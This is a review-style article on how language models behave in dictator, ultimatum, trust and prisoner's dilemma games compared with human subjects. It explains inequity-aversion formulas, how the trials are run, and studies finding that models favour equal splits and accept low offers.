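# Reciprocity and fairness in language models playing economic games

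## The games, the human results and how a model is made to play

Economic games are experiments in which people choose, under fixed rules and usually for real money, how to divide a sum with a stranger or whether to cooperate with one. Economists have used them for decades to measure generosity, fairness, trust and cooperation. Each game puts a player's earnings in conflict with someone else's, so the amount a player gives up shows how much they care about the other person or a principle such as fairness.

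Since 2022 researchers have had language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, play the same games. A language model continues the text it is given, so the researcher writes out the rules, asks for a choice and records the answer. Companies have begun to let these systems shop and negotiate for people, so it matters in practice how a system treats the person on the other side. Social scientists also want to know whether a model's answers can stand in for those of human subjects. For both purposes, the natural comparison is with people playing the same game.

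### Four games and how people play them

In the **dictator game**, one player receives a sum, say $10, and decides how much to pass to a second player, who has no say. Someone who cares only about money keeps all of it. Engel (2011), in *Dictator games*, pooled more than a hundred experiments and found that people give away about 28% on average. About 64% of dictators give something, so the average gift among those who give is roughly 44%. Giving falls by about half when even the experimenters cannot see who gave what. Zhang and Ortmann re-ran Engel's analysis in 2014 and, according to a register of reproductions, FORRT's *Dictator games*, found it robust with the important exception that dictators who may also take money from the other player give less.

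The **ultimatum game** adds a veto. A proposer suggests a division, and the responder accepts or refuses it. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. The prediction for self-interested players comes from backward induction, reasoning from the last move to the first. A responder who cares only about money accepts any positive amount. The proposer foresees this and offers the smallest amount possible.

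People do not play this way. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) combined 75 results from 37 papers and 25 countries. Proposers offered 40.4% of the sum on average, and responders refused 16.2% of offers. In the first experiment of this type, which Güth and colleagues published in 1982, one responder turned down 1.20 marks out of 4 and so got nothing from the game. Offers varied considerably between groups. For example, 21 participants in Peru offered a mean of 26%, and 11 in Japan offered a mean of 51%. Larger sums lower the share offered only slightly (by less than six percentage points between the smallest and largest stakes in the data) and make refusals rarer.

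The **trust game** has an investor and a trustee, who each start with $10 in the original design. The investor sends any part of the $10 to the trustee, the experimenter triples it, and the trustee returns any part of the tripled sum. A selfish trustee would return nothing, so backward induction again predicts that the investor sends nothing. *Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011) gathered 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants. Investors send about half of what they have, and trustees return about 37% of the tripled sum. An investor who starts with $10 would therefore send $5, which becomes $15, and get back about $5.55. On average the investor gains slightly, since the break-even point is a return of one third.

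*Cultures of Kindness*, an earlier working paper by Johnson and Mislin, gives the usual measures. Trust is the fraction of the investor's money sent, and trustworthiness is the fraction of the available money returned. Trust varies widely between studies, from 31% in one to 76% in another. Johnson and Mislin estimate that differences in procedure account for about 40% of the variance in trust and 30% of the variance in trustworthiness. These include the size of the stakes, whether the trustee also starts with money, and whether the experimenter doubles or triples the transfer.

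In the **prisoner's dilemma**, each player chooses to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. A typical version gives both players 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect; if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. Defecting earns more whatever the other player does (5 against 3, or 1 against 0), but both players do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. These payoffs come from *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026). Affonso tested 25 models on 38 games and, drawing on earlier meta-analyses, puts average human cooperation at about 37% when people play once.

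That average mixes games with very different payoffs. Mengel (2018), in *Risk and Temptation*, compared 96 prisoner's dilemma studies with more than 3,500 participants and separated two reasons to defect. One is the risk of cooperating alone (getting 0 where defection would have brought 1), and the other is the temptation to exploit a cooperator (getting 5 where cooperation would have brought 3). Risk best explains differences in cooperation between one-shot games, and temptation best explains them between games repeated a fixed number of times. In a post for the LSE, Mengel gives the example of the television show *Golden Balls*, where two finalists each choose to split or steal a jackpot. A finalist whose opponent steals gets nothing either way, so splitting carries no monetary risk. Contestants cooperate surprisingly often, even though stealing from someone who splits wins the whole jackpot.

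### Motives that look alike

A player may give away half the money from any of several motives, and no single game identifies all of them. Altruism means giving up money with no prospect of return. Inequity aversion means disliking unequal outcomes, whether one is behind or ahead. Reciprocity means paying to reward kind treatment (positive) or to punish unkind treatment (negative). A player may also act fairly for purely strategic reasons, because unfairness would cost them money.

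Strategic fairness is the easiest kind to detect, because the dictator game is the ultimatum game without the veto. Whatever a proposer offers beyond what the same person would give as a dictator is a precaution against refusal. Human offers average 40% in the ultimatum game and 28% in the dictator game, which suggests that about 12 percentage points of the typical ultimatum offer are strategic. This estimate is rough because the averages come from different studies with different people. *Social preferences across different populations* (2017), a meta-analysis of both games, applies the same comparison to hundreds of experiments and tests whether the result depends on a society's economic development.

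Strategy and reciprocity cannot explain giving in the dictator game, because the recipient has done nothing beforehand and cannot respond. The giving could still reflect altruism, inequity aversion or both. To distinguish them, an experimenter can make the recipient richer than the dictator at the start. An altruist may still give, but someone who only dislikes inequality has no reason to, because giving would widen the gap.

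Refusals in the ultimatum game are similarly ambiguous. A responder who turns down 20% may be punishing the proposer, which is negative reciprocity, or may prefer that both players get nothing rather than split the money so unequally. If a random device draws the offer and the responder knows it, a pure reciprocator accepts because there is nobody to punish, while an inequity-averse responder still refuses.

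The trustee's repayment is the standard measure of positive reciprocity, but it too needs a control, because some trustees would have shared the money however they came by it. Johnson and Mislin's working paper cites an experiment by Ashraf and colleagues (2006), who found that trustworthy behaviour came partly from reciprocity and partly from kindness that did not depend on what the investor had done. The control is a dictator game in which the second player receives the same amount from the experimenter. Reciprocity is the extra amount that trustees return when a real investor has sent the money.

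| Motive, taken alone | Gives as dictator | Refuses a low offer | Returns money as trustee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest, including strategic fairness | No | No | No |
| Altruism | Yes | No, since refusal hurts the other player | Yes |
| Inequity aversion | Yes, if strong enough | Yes | Yes, if strong enough and if it narrows a gap |
| Positive reciprocity | No | No | Yes |
| Negative reciprocity | No | Yes | No |

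Reciprocity also differs from the golden rule of treating others as one would wish to be treated, though the two often lead to the same act. A reciprocator responds in kind to what the other player did, while someone following the golden rule treats the other player well even after being treated badly. Both cooperate with a cooperative partner, but against an opponent who defects every time, the reciprocator soon stops cooperating and the follower of the golden rule continues.

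### Inequity aversion as a formula

Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt gave inequity aversion its best-known mathematical form in 1999. For two players, a player's satisfaction, or utility, is

U = own payoff − α · (shortfall) − β · (advantage)

The shortfall is how much less the player has than the other, and the advantage is how much more, so at least one of them is always zero. α measures how much the player minds being behind, and β how much the player minds being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that β is at least 0 and less than 1. They also assumed that β is no larger than α, which means people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead. A selfish player has α = β = 0.

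Take a dictator with a sum of 1 who gives away a share s of no more than half. The dictator keeps 1 − s and is ahead by 1 − 2s, so

U = (1 − s) − β(1 − 2s) = (1 − β) + s(2β − 1)

Each extra unit the dictator gives changes their utility by 2β − 1. If β is above 1/2, this is positive, so the dictator gives until the shares are equal. Giving more would cost money and put the dictator behind, so the best choice is exactly half. If β is below 1/2, the dictator keeps everything. With $10, keeping it all is worth 10 − 6 = 4 when β = 0.6 and 10 − 4 = 6 when β = 0.4, while splitting it equally is worth 5 in both cases.

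A responder in the ultimatum game who faces an offer of s, again below half, is behind by 1 − 2s after accepting. Accepting is worth s − α(1 − 2s), and refusing is worth 0, because both players then have nothing and are equal. The responder therefore refuses when

s < α / (1 + 2α)

The threshold is 1/4 when α = 0.5, 1/3 when α = 1 and 2/5 when α = 2. It stays below 1/2 however large α becomes, so no player of this kind refuses an equal split.

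A proposer with β below 1/2 who knows that the responder's α is 1 will offer a third (or a cent more) and keep the rest. The offer looks considerate but is wholly strategic, which explains how selfish proposers can make substantial offers as long as some responders will give up money to reject a bad one.

The Fehr–Schmidt formula predicts that a dictator gives either nothing or half, except at exactly β = 1/2, where the dictator is indifferent. To reproduce the average human gift of 28%, about 57% of people would have to split equally and 43% would have to keep everything. In fact 64% give something, and some of them give amounts in between. The formula also depends only on outcomes, so a Fehr–Schmidt responder refuses a low offer from a dice roll as readily as one from a person. It therefore doesn't include reciprocity.

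It can nevertheless look like reciprocity. In the trust game with equal starting sums, a trustee with β above 1/2 returns money until the two players are level, which takes two thirds of the tripled sum. If 55% of trustees did this and the rest returned nothing, the average would be about 37%, the human figure, even though no trustee was rewarding the investor for sending money. In the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above, such a player prefers to cooperate with a cooperator once β exceeds 0.4, and always defects against a defector. An observer would call this conditional cooperation and might take it for gratitude. Average repayments and cooperation rates alone therefore cannot show whether players are reciprocating.

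### Playing more than once

When the same two players meet repeatedly, playing fairly can be in each player's own interest, because the other can punish them later. The strength of this incentive depends on whether they know when the game ends. If they know it lasts ten rounds, a self-interested player defects in round ten, because nobody can retaliate afterward. Both players know this in round nine, so they gain nothing by cooperating then and defect in that round too, and so on back to the first round. This reasoning, called backward induction, predicts defection in every round. Human players don't follow it exactly. Drawing on earlier experiments, Affonso puts their cooperation in the last round at between 10 and 20%.

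The prediction changes if the game has no known end. Experimenters set a continuation probability, the chance that another round follows. Two strategies serve as reference points. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Grim trigger cooperates until the other player defects once, then defects in every later round.

If the game continues after each round with probability p, cooperating forever against grim trigger earns 3 points a round, for an expected total of 3/(1 − p). Defecting earns 5 once and then 1 a round, for a total of 5 + p/(1 − p). Cooperation does at least as well when 3 ≥ 5 − 4p, that is, when p is 1/2 or more. Tit-for-tat is easier to exploit, since a player can alternate between defecting and cooperating. This earns 5 and 0 alternately, for a total of 5/(1 − p²), and constant cooperation does at least as well only when p is 2/3 or more.

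People often cooperate more or less than these calculations predict. *Facing the Grim Truth*, a study in which people played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against robot opponents, starts from the observation that subjects sometimes cooperate in a one-shot game and sometimes cooperate too little when the game can go on indefinitely. Its results suggest that people are biased towards cooperation and that thinking ability plays a part in carrying out a strategy. So a player's choices may reflect what the player wants or how well the player has worked out the game.

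Researchers summarise repeated play with two conditional rates. One is the probability of cooperating after the other player cooperated in the previous round. The other, the forgiveness rate, is the probability of cooperating after the other player defected. The name "forgiveness rate" can mislead, because tit-for-tat and grim trigger both always answer a defection with a defection and so both have a rate of zero. They differ only when an opponent who has defected cooperates again, since tit-for-tat then cooperates in the next round and grim trigger keeps defecting.

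### How a trial runs

A language model can't sit in a laboratory or be paid, so researchers run the whole experiment through text. Affonso's procedure for the prisoner's dilemma is typical of repeated games. Each prompt first gives the rules, including the payoffs and the number of rounds. It then lists what both players did in every round so far, because the model has no other record of earlier requests, and ends by asking for this round's choice. The program adds each answer to the list before sending the next prompt, so the prompt for round seven of ten lists six past pairs of moves.

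In place of "cooperate" and "defect", the model sees two letters, such as J and F. For each trial, the program picks the letters at random from six pairs and shuffles the order in which it presents them. This guards against a model choosing an option because its name sounds virtuous or because it comes first. Models can still recognise the game from its payoffs, because the prisoner's dilemma is among the most written-about situations in social science and they learned from a large share of the written record. In the sample answers that Affonso prints, models name cooperation and defection unprompted and then give the letter.

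Dictator trials need no history of earlier rounds. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) wrote ten neutral versions of one instruction, which told the model that it had an amount of something and asked it to divide this with a participant. They ran each version ten times on eight models, for up to 100 answers per model and condition. The instruction followed a system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's message, which by default was a single sentence telling the model that it was a helpful assistant. The model answered in its own words, and then the same model coded its answer as the amounts kept and given, or as a refusal to play. Einwiller and colleagues dropped refusals and badly formed answers. They had each model code its own answers for simplicity, so there was no independent check on the coding.

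Both studies set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each next word, to 1.0. Near zero, the model almost always picks the most likely word, so repeated runs are nearly identical. At 1.0 it samples from its own probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Researchers therefore run the prompt many times and report a mean or a distribution. A hundred answers from one model show how much that model varies under one description of the game, not how much a hundred people differ from one another. The human 28% is an average over people who keep everything, people who split evenly and people in between, and a model could match it by giving 28% every time.

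The prompt mentions dollars or points, but the model neither receives nor loses any. Oosterbeek and colleagues left studies with hypothetical stakes out of their human averages, so none of the experiments on language models would qualify under their rule. This is one of several reasons to ask how fair it is to compare models with people. Johnson and Mislin found that people in the trust game send significantly different amounts when they play with a simulated counterpart, and models often play with simulated counterparts too.

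A model can play against a copy of itself (self-play), a different model (cross-play) or a script with a fixed strategy, such as always-cooperate, always-defect or tit-for-tat. Self-play takes few resources and shows what happens if the same product acts for both sides of a deal. It may show little about retaliation, though. For example, if both copies always cooperate, there is no defection to punish or forgive. In cross-play, each model's cooperation rate depends partly on which models it played. With a script, the researcher controls the opponent's strategy, so any change in the model's play between scripts must come from the model, apart from sampling noise. Affonso used 13 scripts for the prisoner's dilemma.

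An overall cooperation rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the opponents. Over ten rounds, a player following tit-for-tat cooperates 100% of the time against always-cooperate but only 10% of the time against always-defect, because it cooperates only in the first round. In Affonso's study, sixteen mostly smaller models played one another, themselves and the scripts, with five trials per pairing. Nine frontier models, the most capable ones, played only the scripts, with one trial per pairing. The two groups' cooperation rates are thus based on different opponents and different amounts of data.

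## Generosity in the dictator game

Researchers tested language models on the dictator game almost as soon as chat systems reached the public. In 2023 the economist John Horton gave a model from OpenAI's GPT-3 family a set of choices that Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin had given people in 2002. In one of them, described in Phelps and Russell's *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation* (2023), the dictator could take 600 units and leave the other player 300, or take 500 and leave the other player 700. Charness and Rabin's subjects tended to choose the options that helped the other player, even at a small cost to themselves. Horton prefaced the choices with one-line character descriptions, such as a person who cares only about fairness between the players. According to Einwiller and colleagues, a later version of this work, by Filippas, Horton and Manning, confirmed that GPT-3.5 and an early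 GPT-4 could reproduce results from human experiments.

In 2023, Philip Brookins and Jason DeBacker tested GPT-3.5 on the standard dictator game. They told it to act as an undergraduate so that they could compare its choices with those of student subjects. GPT-3.5 tended to give away half and played more fairly than the students, which Brookins and DeBacker interpreted as an expression of fairness. Later studies have often found the equal split in many more models, but there is less support for interpreting it as an expression of fairness.

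### How much models give

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, compared people with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two much smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each model decided how much of $100 to give to another player. The prompt assigned no persona, and each model ran at its default temperature, from 0.3 for DeepSeek to 1 for GPT-4o. The researchers asked each model until it had given 100 valid answers. The human data came from an earlier study by Mei and colleagues, whose games they reused.

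GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Qwen all gave significantly more than people did, but Wang and colleagues report no such difference for Llama. GPT-4o gave exactly $50 all 100 times, whereas about a third of human dictators in Engel's pooled data keep everything. The models' choices also varied less than people's. Wang and colleagues computed the standard deviation of each player's choices as a fraction of the available range and averaged it over the dictator game and four other tasks. It was 0.231 for people, 0.218 for Llama, 0.110 for Qwen, 0.054 for GPT-4o and 0.030 for DeepSeek.

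Einwiller and colleagues tested more broadly than Wang and colleagues, using ten wordings instead of a single prompt. Their eight models were mostly small or fast versions from 2024 and 2025: Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok 3 mini, Llama 3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B, and DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-7B, which Wang and colleagues also tested. Most models centred on an equal split. When they deviated, they usually gave more than half, and Grok, Gemini and Llama often gave away most of the money. DeepSeek and Claude hardly moved from 50/50 under any condition, while Gemini, Grok and to some extent Mixtral were erratic. The system prompt, the amount and the currency each affected how much some models gave.

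Qwen was the exception, keeping the larger share more often than the other models did. This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' finding that the same Qwen model was more generous than people. Einwiller and colleagues compared Qwen with seven other models, most of which gave half or more. A model can give less than those and still give more than the 28% that people give on average.

Llama-3.1-8B looks ordinary in the 2025 comparison but generous in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study by an overlapping team that put the model's average gift at 46.4%. Zhang and colleagues calculated this figure from the model's ten most likely next words or numbers, keeping the valid amounts and weighting them by probability, instead of collecting written answers. They also compared the model with Engel's human average of 28%, while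 the 2025 team compared it with Mei and colleagues' subjects. Either difference could explain why the two studies disagree.

Not every model gives half, and the instructions matter a great deal. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, tested ten models with sums from 20 to 200,000 rupees (roughly $0.24 to $2,400) and collected about 1,500 dictator decisions from most of them. They adapted their instructions from a human ultimatum experiment designed to draw out low offers. The instructions therefore told the model that it would earn the most money by giving the least possible, and also told it to respond as if it were human and to reply with only a number.

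Under these instructions DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, gave almost nothing at any sum. At the largest sum GPT-3.5 Turbo gave an average of 15.9%, far below the half that Brookins and DeBacker had seen. Other models' gifts can be roughly inferred from their ultimatum offers. Claude Opus 4.1 offered about 20% as an ultimatum proposer and consistently gave less as a dictator. Claude Sonnet 4.5 offered about 37% and gave more than that as a dictator. Nobody has run the same dictator instructions on people, so it is unknown whether Opus 4.1 is less generous than a human player would be. A sentence about earnings does not lower every model's gifts equally, and two models from one company can differ by a factor of almost two.

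The newest models in these dictator studies date from late 2025. For models released in 2026, the nearest evidence comes from the collective-risk game in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026). In this game, a group contributes to a common pot over ten rounds, and its members may lose what they have kept if the group misses a target. Each model played with partners who always contributed their fair share of 2 units a round. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite contributed exactly 2 in every round of all 50 games, and GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 46 of 50. Grok 4.20 contributed 2 every round in some games and 4 every round in the others. In 47 of 50 games, Qwen3-235B contributed 2 in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last, which left the group 2 units short of the target.

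The order resembles that in Einwiller and colleagues' results, with most models at the equal share, Grok sometimes above it and Qwen below. The similarity is only suggestive, because a player in this game, unlike a dictator, protects its own savings by paying.

### Three readings of the equal split

Besides altruism and inequity aversion, an equal split could reflect convention. Half is the number people most readily associate with sharing, which makes it what economists call a focal point, and a model that has learned to avoid objectionable answers may well produce it. Einwiller and colleagues mention the related possibility that models fall back on fairness as a safe answer, as well as training biases and a lack of self-interest. They consider these explanations hard to separate.

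Each reading predicts a gift of $50 out of $100 in an ordinary dictator game, so that game cannot distinguish between them. Their predictions differ once the price of giving changes, for example, when the experimenter multiplies every dollar given by 4 before the recipient gets it.

A dictator who follows the convention still gives $50, keeping $50 and leaving the recipient with $200. An inequity-averse dictator wants the final amounts to match. If the dictator gives x dollars, the two end up with 100 − x and 4x, which are equal when x is 20, so both get $80. The Fehr–Schmidt formula gives the same answer for any dictator whose β (the dislike of being ahead) is above 0.2. Each dollar given costs the dictator one dollar and narrows the gap by five, so giving raises the dictator's utility as long as 5β is more than 1. Giving more than $20 would leave the dictator behind, so the dictator stops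 there.

An altruist cares about how much good the gift does, and a multiplier of 4 makes each dollar do more. How much more the altruist gives depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. One simple case is a dictator who maximises

√(own payoff) + √(recipient's payoff)

so that both people count equally and each further dollar matters less than the one before. With no multiplier this dictator gives $50. With a multiplier of 4, the best choice satisfies x = 4(100 − x), which makes the gift $80. The dictator keeps $20 and the recipient gets $320. If the multiplier is 0.25, so that most of each dollar disappears on the way, the predictions for altruism and inequity aversion swap places.

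| Reading | Each $1 given is worth $1 | Each $1 given is worth $4 | Each $1 given is worth $0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convention of giving half | Gives $50 (ends 50 and 50) | Gives $50 (ends 50 and 200) | Gives $50 (ends 50 and 12.50) |
| Inequity aversion | Gives $50 (ends 50 and 50) | Gives $20 (ends 80 and 80) | Gives $80 (ends 20 and 20) |
| Altruism, square-root form | Gives $50 (ends 50 and 50) | Gives $80 (ends 20 and 320) | Gives $20 (ends 80 and 5) |

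The amounts in brackets are the dictator's and then the recipient's. In the inequity-averse row, the dictator is assumed to strongly dislike being ahead (a high β). At a multiplier of 0.25, each dollar given narrows the gap by only $1.25, so the dictator gives only if β exceeds 0.8. A dictator with β = 0.6 would split equally in the ordinary game but give nothing at this multiplier.

Dodivers and Rafai (2025), in *Uncovering the fairness of AI*, repeated Brookins and DeBacker's experiment with a multiplier added to the donations. GPT-3.5's choices fitted a focal point, which undercuts the original interpretation of its equal splits as fairness. GPT-4o's choices fitted altruism better than inequity aversion. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, GPT-4o's model family gave exactly $50 in all 100 trials. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o can therefore make almost the same choices in the standard game while following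 different rules.

However, an altruist who maximises the sum of the logarithms of the two payoffs, instead of the square roots, gives $50 whatever the multiplier, just like a player who follows the convention. The logarithm of 4x is log 4 + log x, so the multiplier only adds a constant and does not change the best choice. A model that always gives half might therefore be this kind of altruist. Giving the recipient a starting sum would distinguish the two. If the recipient already has $60 and there is no multiplier, both altruists and the inequity-averse dictator give $20, which leaves each player with $80, while someone who simply gives half still gives $50.

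A second set of results from Wang and colleagues has the same gap. Each model divided 100 points between itself and another player in every one of 25 rounds. Points converted to money at a different rate for each player, and the rates changed from round to round. The researchers scored how consistent the choices were with maximising some utility function, on a scale where 1 means perfect consistency. GPT-4o scored 0.994, DeepSeek 0.999, Qwen 0.994 and Llama 0.968, while average scores in comparable human experiments range from 0.860 to 0.967. We cannot use these scores to distinguish a considered preference about other people's money from a habit. A program that gave each player 50 points in every round, ignoring the exchange rates, would score a perfect 1, because its choices match those of the logarithmic altruist.

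Einwiller and colleagues found that Grok, Gemini and Llama often gave away most of the sum. Inequity aversion cannot explain these gifts, because an inequity-averse dictator never gives more than half in the ordinary game. The gifts don't fit the convention of giving half either. They might reflect altruism, but a player with no stake in the money could also give it away without much concern for the recipient.

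The other result suggests that the model follows a convention of splitting evenly. When Zhang and colleagues told Llama-3.1-8B in the system prompt that it was a generous decision maker, its average gift rose only from 46.4% to 49.1%. Calling it selfish lowered the gift to 22.1%. The model's generosity seems to stop at half, whereas a model that weighed the recipient's gain against its own loss would probably give well over half at least some of the time when told to be generous.

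In its written answers, DeepSeek-V3 used more connecting words, such as "because" and "therefore", when it split the money equally than when it favoured one side. Einwiller and colleagues suggest that this indicates deeper reasoning. It could just as well mean that the model has seen more justifications for equal splits than for other splits.

A rule found with one set of instructions may also fail under another. In *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) fitted simple models of behaviour on some wordings of seven economic tasks, including the dictator game. These models of behaviour often predicted choices less accurately when the wording changed but the payoffs did not. GPT-4o's altruism in Dodivers and Rafai's multiplier test is therefore evidence about its behaviour in that test, which needs to be repeated with other wordings before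 the altruism can be called a general trait.

### What "too generous" means for a player with no use for money

A model has nothing of its own to give up, so the size of its gift does not measure concern for the other player in the way a person's gift does. Wang and colleagues add that a model may not have the kind of utility function that payment is meant to influence. They still include a hypothetical payment rule in their prompts to stay close to the human experiments, but suspect that removing it would change little.

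The claim that models are exaggeratedly generous may simply mean that, on average, models give away about half of the money and people give 28%. When the prompt asks the model to answer as a human would, as Polachek and colleagues' prompt did, the gap is a prediction error, which matters to social scientists who hope to use models in place of human subjects.

When a model divides someone else's money, a larger gift is not necessarily more generous. Suppose a person who would give away $28 out of $100 asks a model to make the division. If the model gives a stranger $50, the person it represents loses $22 more than they would have given. Whether the gift is too large depends on what that person wanted.

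Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked 1,153 people in the UK to rate how appropriate each of the eleven whole-pound ways of dividing £10 was. Half rated a human dictator, and the other half rated a language model to which a person had delegated the decision. Participants could earn a bonus for picking the rating that most others in their group picked, so the answers measure what people believe the shared standard to be. Niszczota and Antoniou had expected the most appropriate split to be higher for a model, but participants rated the equal split most appropriate for both.

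This suggests that the models that give half are doing what people say a dictator should do, although people give much less when the money is real. Training on human writing could plausibly produce this, since there is far more text about how one ought to share than there are records of what people kept. Making a model behave more like people would therefore not necessarily please its users. Niszczota and Antoniou's participants judged the model's divisions less appropriate overall than the same divisions by a person, so a model that gave away 28% on someone's behalf would probably be judged more harshly than a human who did so.

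## Fair offers and refusals in the ultimatum game

A model's offer of half in the ultimatum game may reflect a concern for fairness or only the risk of refusal, so researchers need to compare its offers with what it gives in the dictator game, where the other player cannot refuse. Its refusals are better evidence of negative reciprocity because refusing means giving up money, but they can also reflect an aversion to getting less than the other player.

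### The first simulations

Researchers ran the ultimatum game on language models before ChatGPT existed. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022) wrote the record of an experiment in which a person with a title and surname received an offer. They then measured how likely the model was to continue the record with an acceptance or a refusal, rather than asking it what it would do. They changed the names to simulate many participants.

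The largest model's answers were consistent with human results, while smaller models accepted offers at about the same rate regardless of the amount. Acceptance of a $2 offer also varied with the genders of the two simulated players, which Aher and colleagues called a chivalry effect.

These are predictions about people, not choices by the model. Aher and colleagues worried that the models' training data described the classic experiments, so they wrote new material for their other three studies, but not for the ultimatum game. The largest model may therefore have reproduced findings from its training data rather than made independent predictions. Most later studies treat the model as a player.

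### Offers compared with gifts

People offer roughly 12 percentage points more as proposers in the ultimatum game than they give in the dictator game. Wang and colleagues had the same four models play both games and also asked each model, as responder, for the smallest share of $100 it would accept. The table compares the models with people.

| Model | Gift as dictator | Offer as proposer | Smallest acceptable offer |
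|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Higher ($50 every time) | No difference reported | Lower ($1 every time) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Higher | No difference reported | Not lower |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Higher | Higher | Lower |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No difference reported | No difference reported | Lower |

GPT-4o and DeepSeek gave more than people when the other player had no veto, but offered about as much as people when the other player had one. The veto therefore raises their offers less than it raises human offers. GPT-4o already gives half in the dictator game, where the other player has no veto, and hardly any responder refuses half. It has almost no reason to offer more when the other player can refuse, so the risk of refusal explains little of its generosity.

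Other models do seem to take precautions against refusal. In Polachek and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 4.1 offered more as a proposer than it gave as a dictator, so part of its offer was strategic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 offered less as a proposer than it gave as a dictator, which fear of refusal cannot explain. The mention of a possible refusal may have made the task look more like bargaining than sharing, but nobody has tested this.

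Affonso reports newer models' offers by developer. Anthropic's models offered 40 to 50% of the sum, at or above the human average of 40%, and OpenAI's newest models offered less. The Anthropic models included Sonnet 4.5, which offered somewhat less, 37%, under Polachek and colleagues' instructions. Affonso's games usually lasted ten rounds against the same opponent, which gives a proposer another reason to be generous, since a responder offended by one offer can refuse the next. Affonso also recorded refusals, but the published comparison between developers covers only offers.

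### How little models accept

In Wang and colleagues' study, every model except DeepSeek was willing to accept less than people were. Two other studies had similar results. Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) tested nine models of the GPT-4 and Llama 2 generation in *LLM economicus?*. They first checked whether each model could work out what both players would earn from a given offer, and six could. They then gave these six concrete offers, 100 times each, and fitted the Fehr–Schmidt formula to the answers. The models' α, the dislike of earning less than the other player, was generally lower than people's, and their β, the dislike of earning more, was at or above the human level. Llama 2 13B was the exception and refused every offer.

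Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, used a similar method on Gemma-7B, a small open model from Google, with sums from $2 to $10. As a responder, Gemma accepted any positive offer. As a proposer, it offered 46 to 48% of the sum on average in the runs that gave the players male or female names.

### Stating a limit and facing an offer

Wang and colleagues asked the model in advance for the lowest offer it would accept, while Ross and Corazzini and their colleagues showed it an offer and asked whether it accepted. The two methods give the same answer for a player who follows the Fehr–Schmidt formula, but they may not for real players.

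A responder who names a minimum offer in advance has no unfair offer to punish yet. A person may calmly decide that $10 out of $100 is better than nothing, then refuse it when somebody proposes to keep $90. A stated minimum therefore measures what the responder plans to do, and may miss the part of negative reciprocity that depends on provocation.

Using a single limit also assumes that a player who accepts one offer will accept every larger one, which is not always true of people. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) cites earlier work in which responders often refused extremely generous offers because the offers seemed manipulative or insincere. Testing concrete offers at every level would reveal such refusals, as well as models like Llama 2 13B that refuse everything.

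The form of the answer also matters. When Wang and colleagues replaced free answers with a list of 21 amounts in steps of $5, GPT-4o could no longer answer $1, and its lowest options were $0 and $5. Across all their games, this change significantly altered 11 of 20 results. When Ross and colleagues presented specific offers, they had the model calculate both players' earnings before it decided. Writing out "I get $1 or I get nothing" might encourage acceptance.

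*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tested models on every unfair offer of at least 1 unit, in several equivalent wordings, and allowed them to answer only "accept" or "reject". The researchers also steered the models towards sadness or disgust, because earlier experiments had found that people in these moods refuse more unfair offers. Most models also refused more often when steered this way. The researchers suspect that the models match people here because the training data often describe the ultimatum game and its emotional effects.

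Gemma and most of Ross and colleagues' models also accepted low offers when they faced them, so low acceptance limits are not merely a product of asking models for a number. However, an experimenter can raise a model's refusal rate by assigning it a mood.

### Do the models dislike being ahead but not behind?

In the Fehr–Schmidt formula, a responder refuses any share below α/(1 + 2α). Turned round, this threshold puts a ceiling on α: a player who accepts a share s of less than half must have

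α ≤ s / (1 − 2s)

GPT-4o gives half as a dictator, so its β, the weight on being ahead, would be above 0.5. It accepts $1 out of $100, so its α, the weight on being behind, could be at most 0.01/0.98, or about 0.01. Corazzini and colleagues put typical human values at 0.6 to 1.0 for α and 0.2 to 0.3 for β. A person with those values would refuse anything below 27 to 33% of the sum, depending on α, and would keep everything as a dictator. GPT-4o's values would also violate Fehr and Schmidt's assumption that β never exceeds α.

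The published estimates of α (dislike of being behind) and β (dislike of being ahead) should be treated with caution. Corazzini and colleagues estimate Gemma's α at about 0.45 and its β at about 0.54. An α of 0.45 would mean refusing any offer below 24%, including $2 out of $10, yet they also report that Gemma accepts any positive offer. The small sums probably explain the mismatch. Offers were in whole dollars, so the lowest positive offer was a quarter of a $4 sum but only a tenth of a $10 sum. Accepting $1 out of $4 is compatible with any α up to 0.5, while accepting $1 out of $10 requires an α of at most 0.125. Judging by the formula, Gemma's dislike of being behind is probably weaker than the published figure.

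The β estimate has a different weakness because Corazzini and colleagues derived it from ultimatum offers, which may be partly or wholly strategic. Dictator gifts are a safer guide to β because the recipient cannot refuse them. GPT-4o gives half in the dictator game, which supports a high β.

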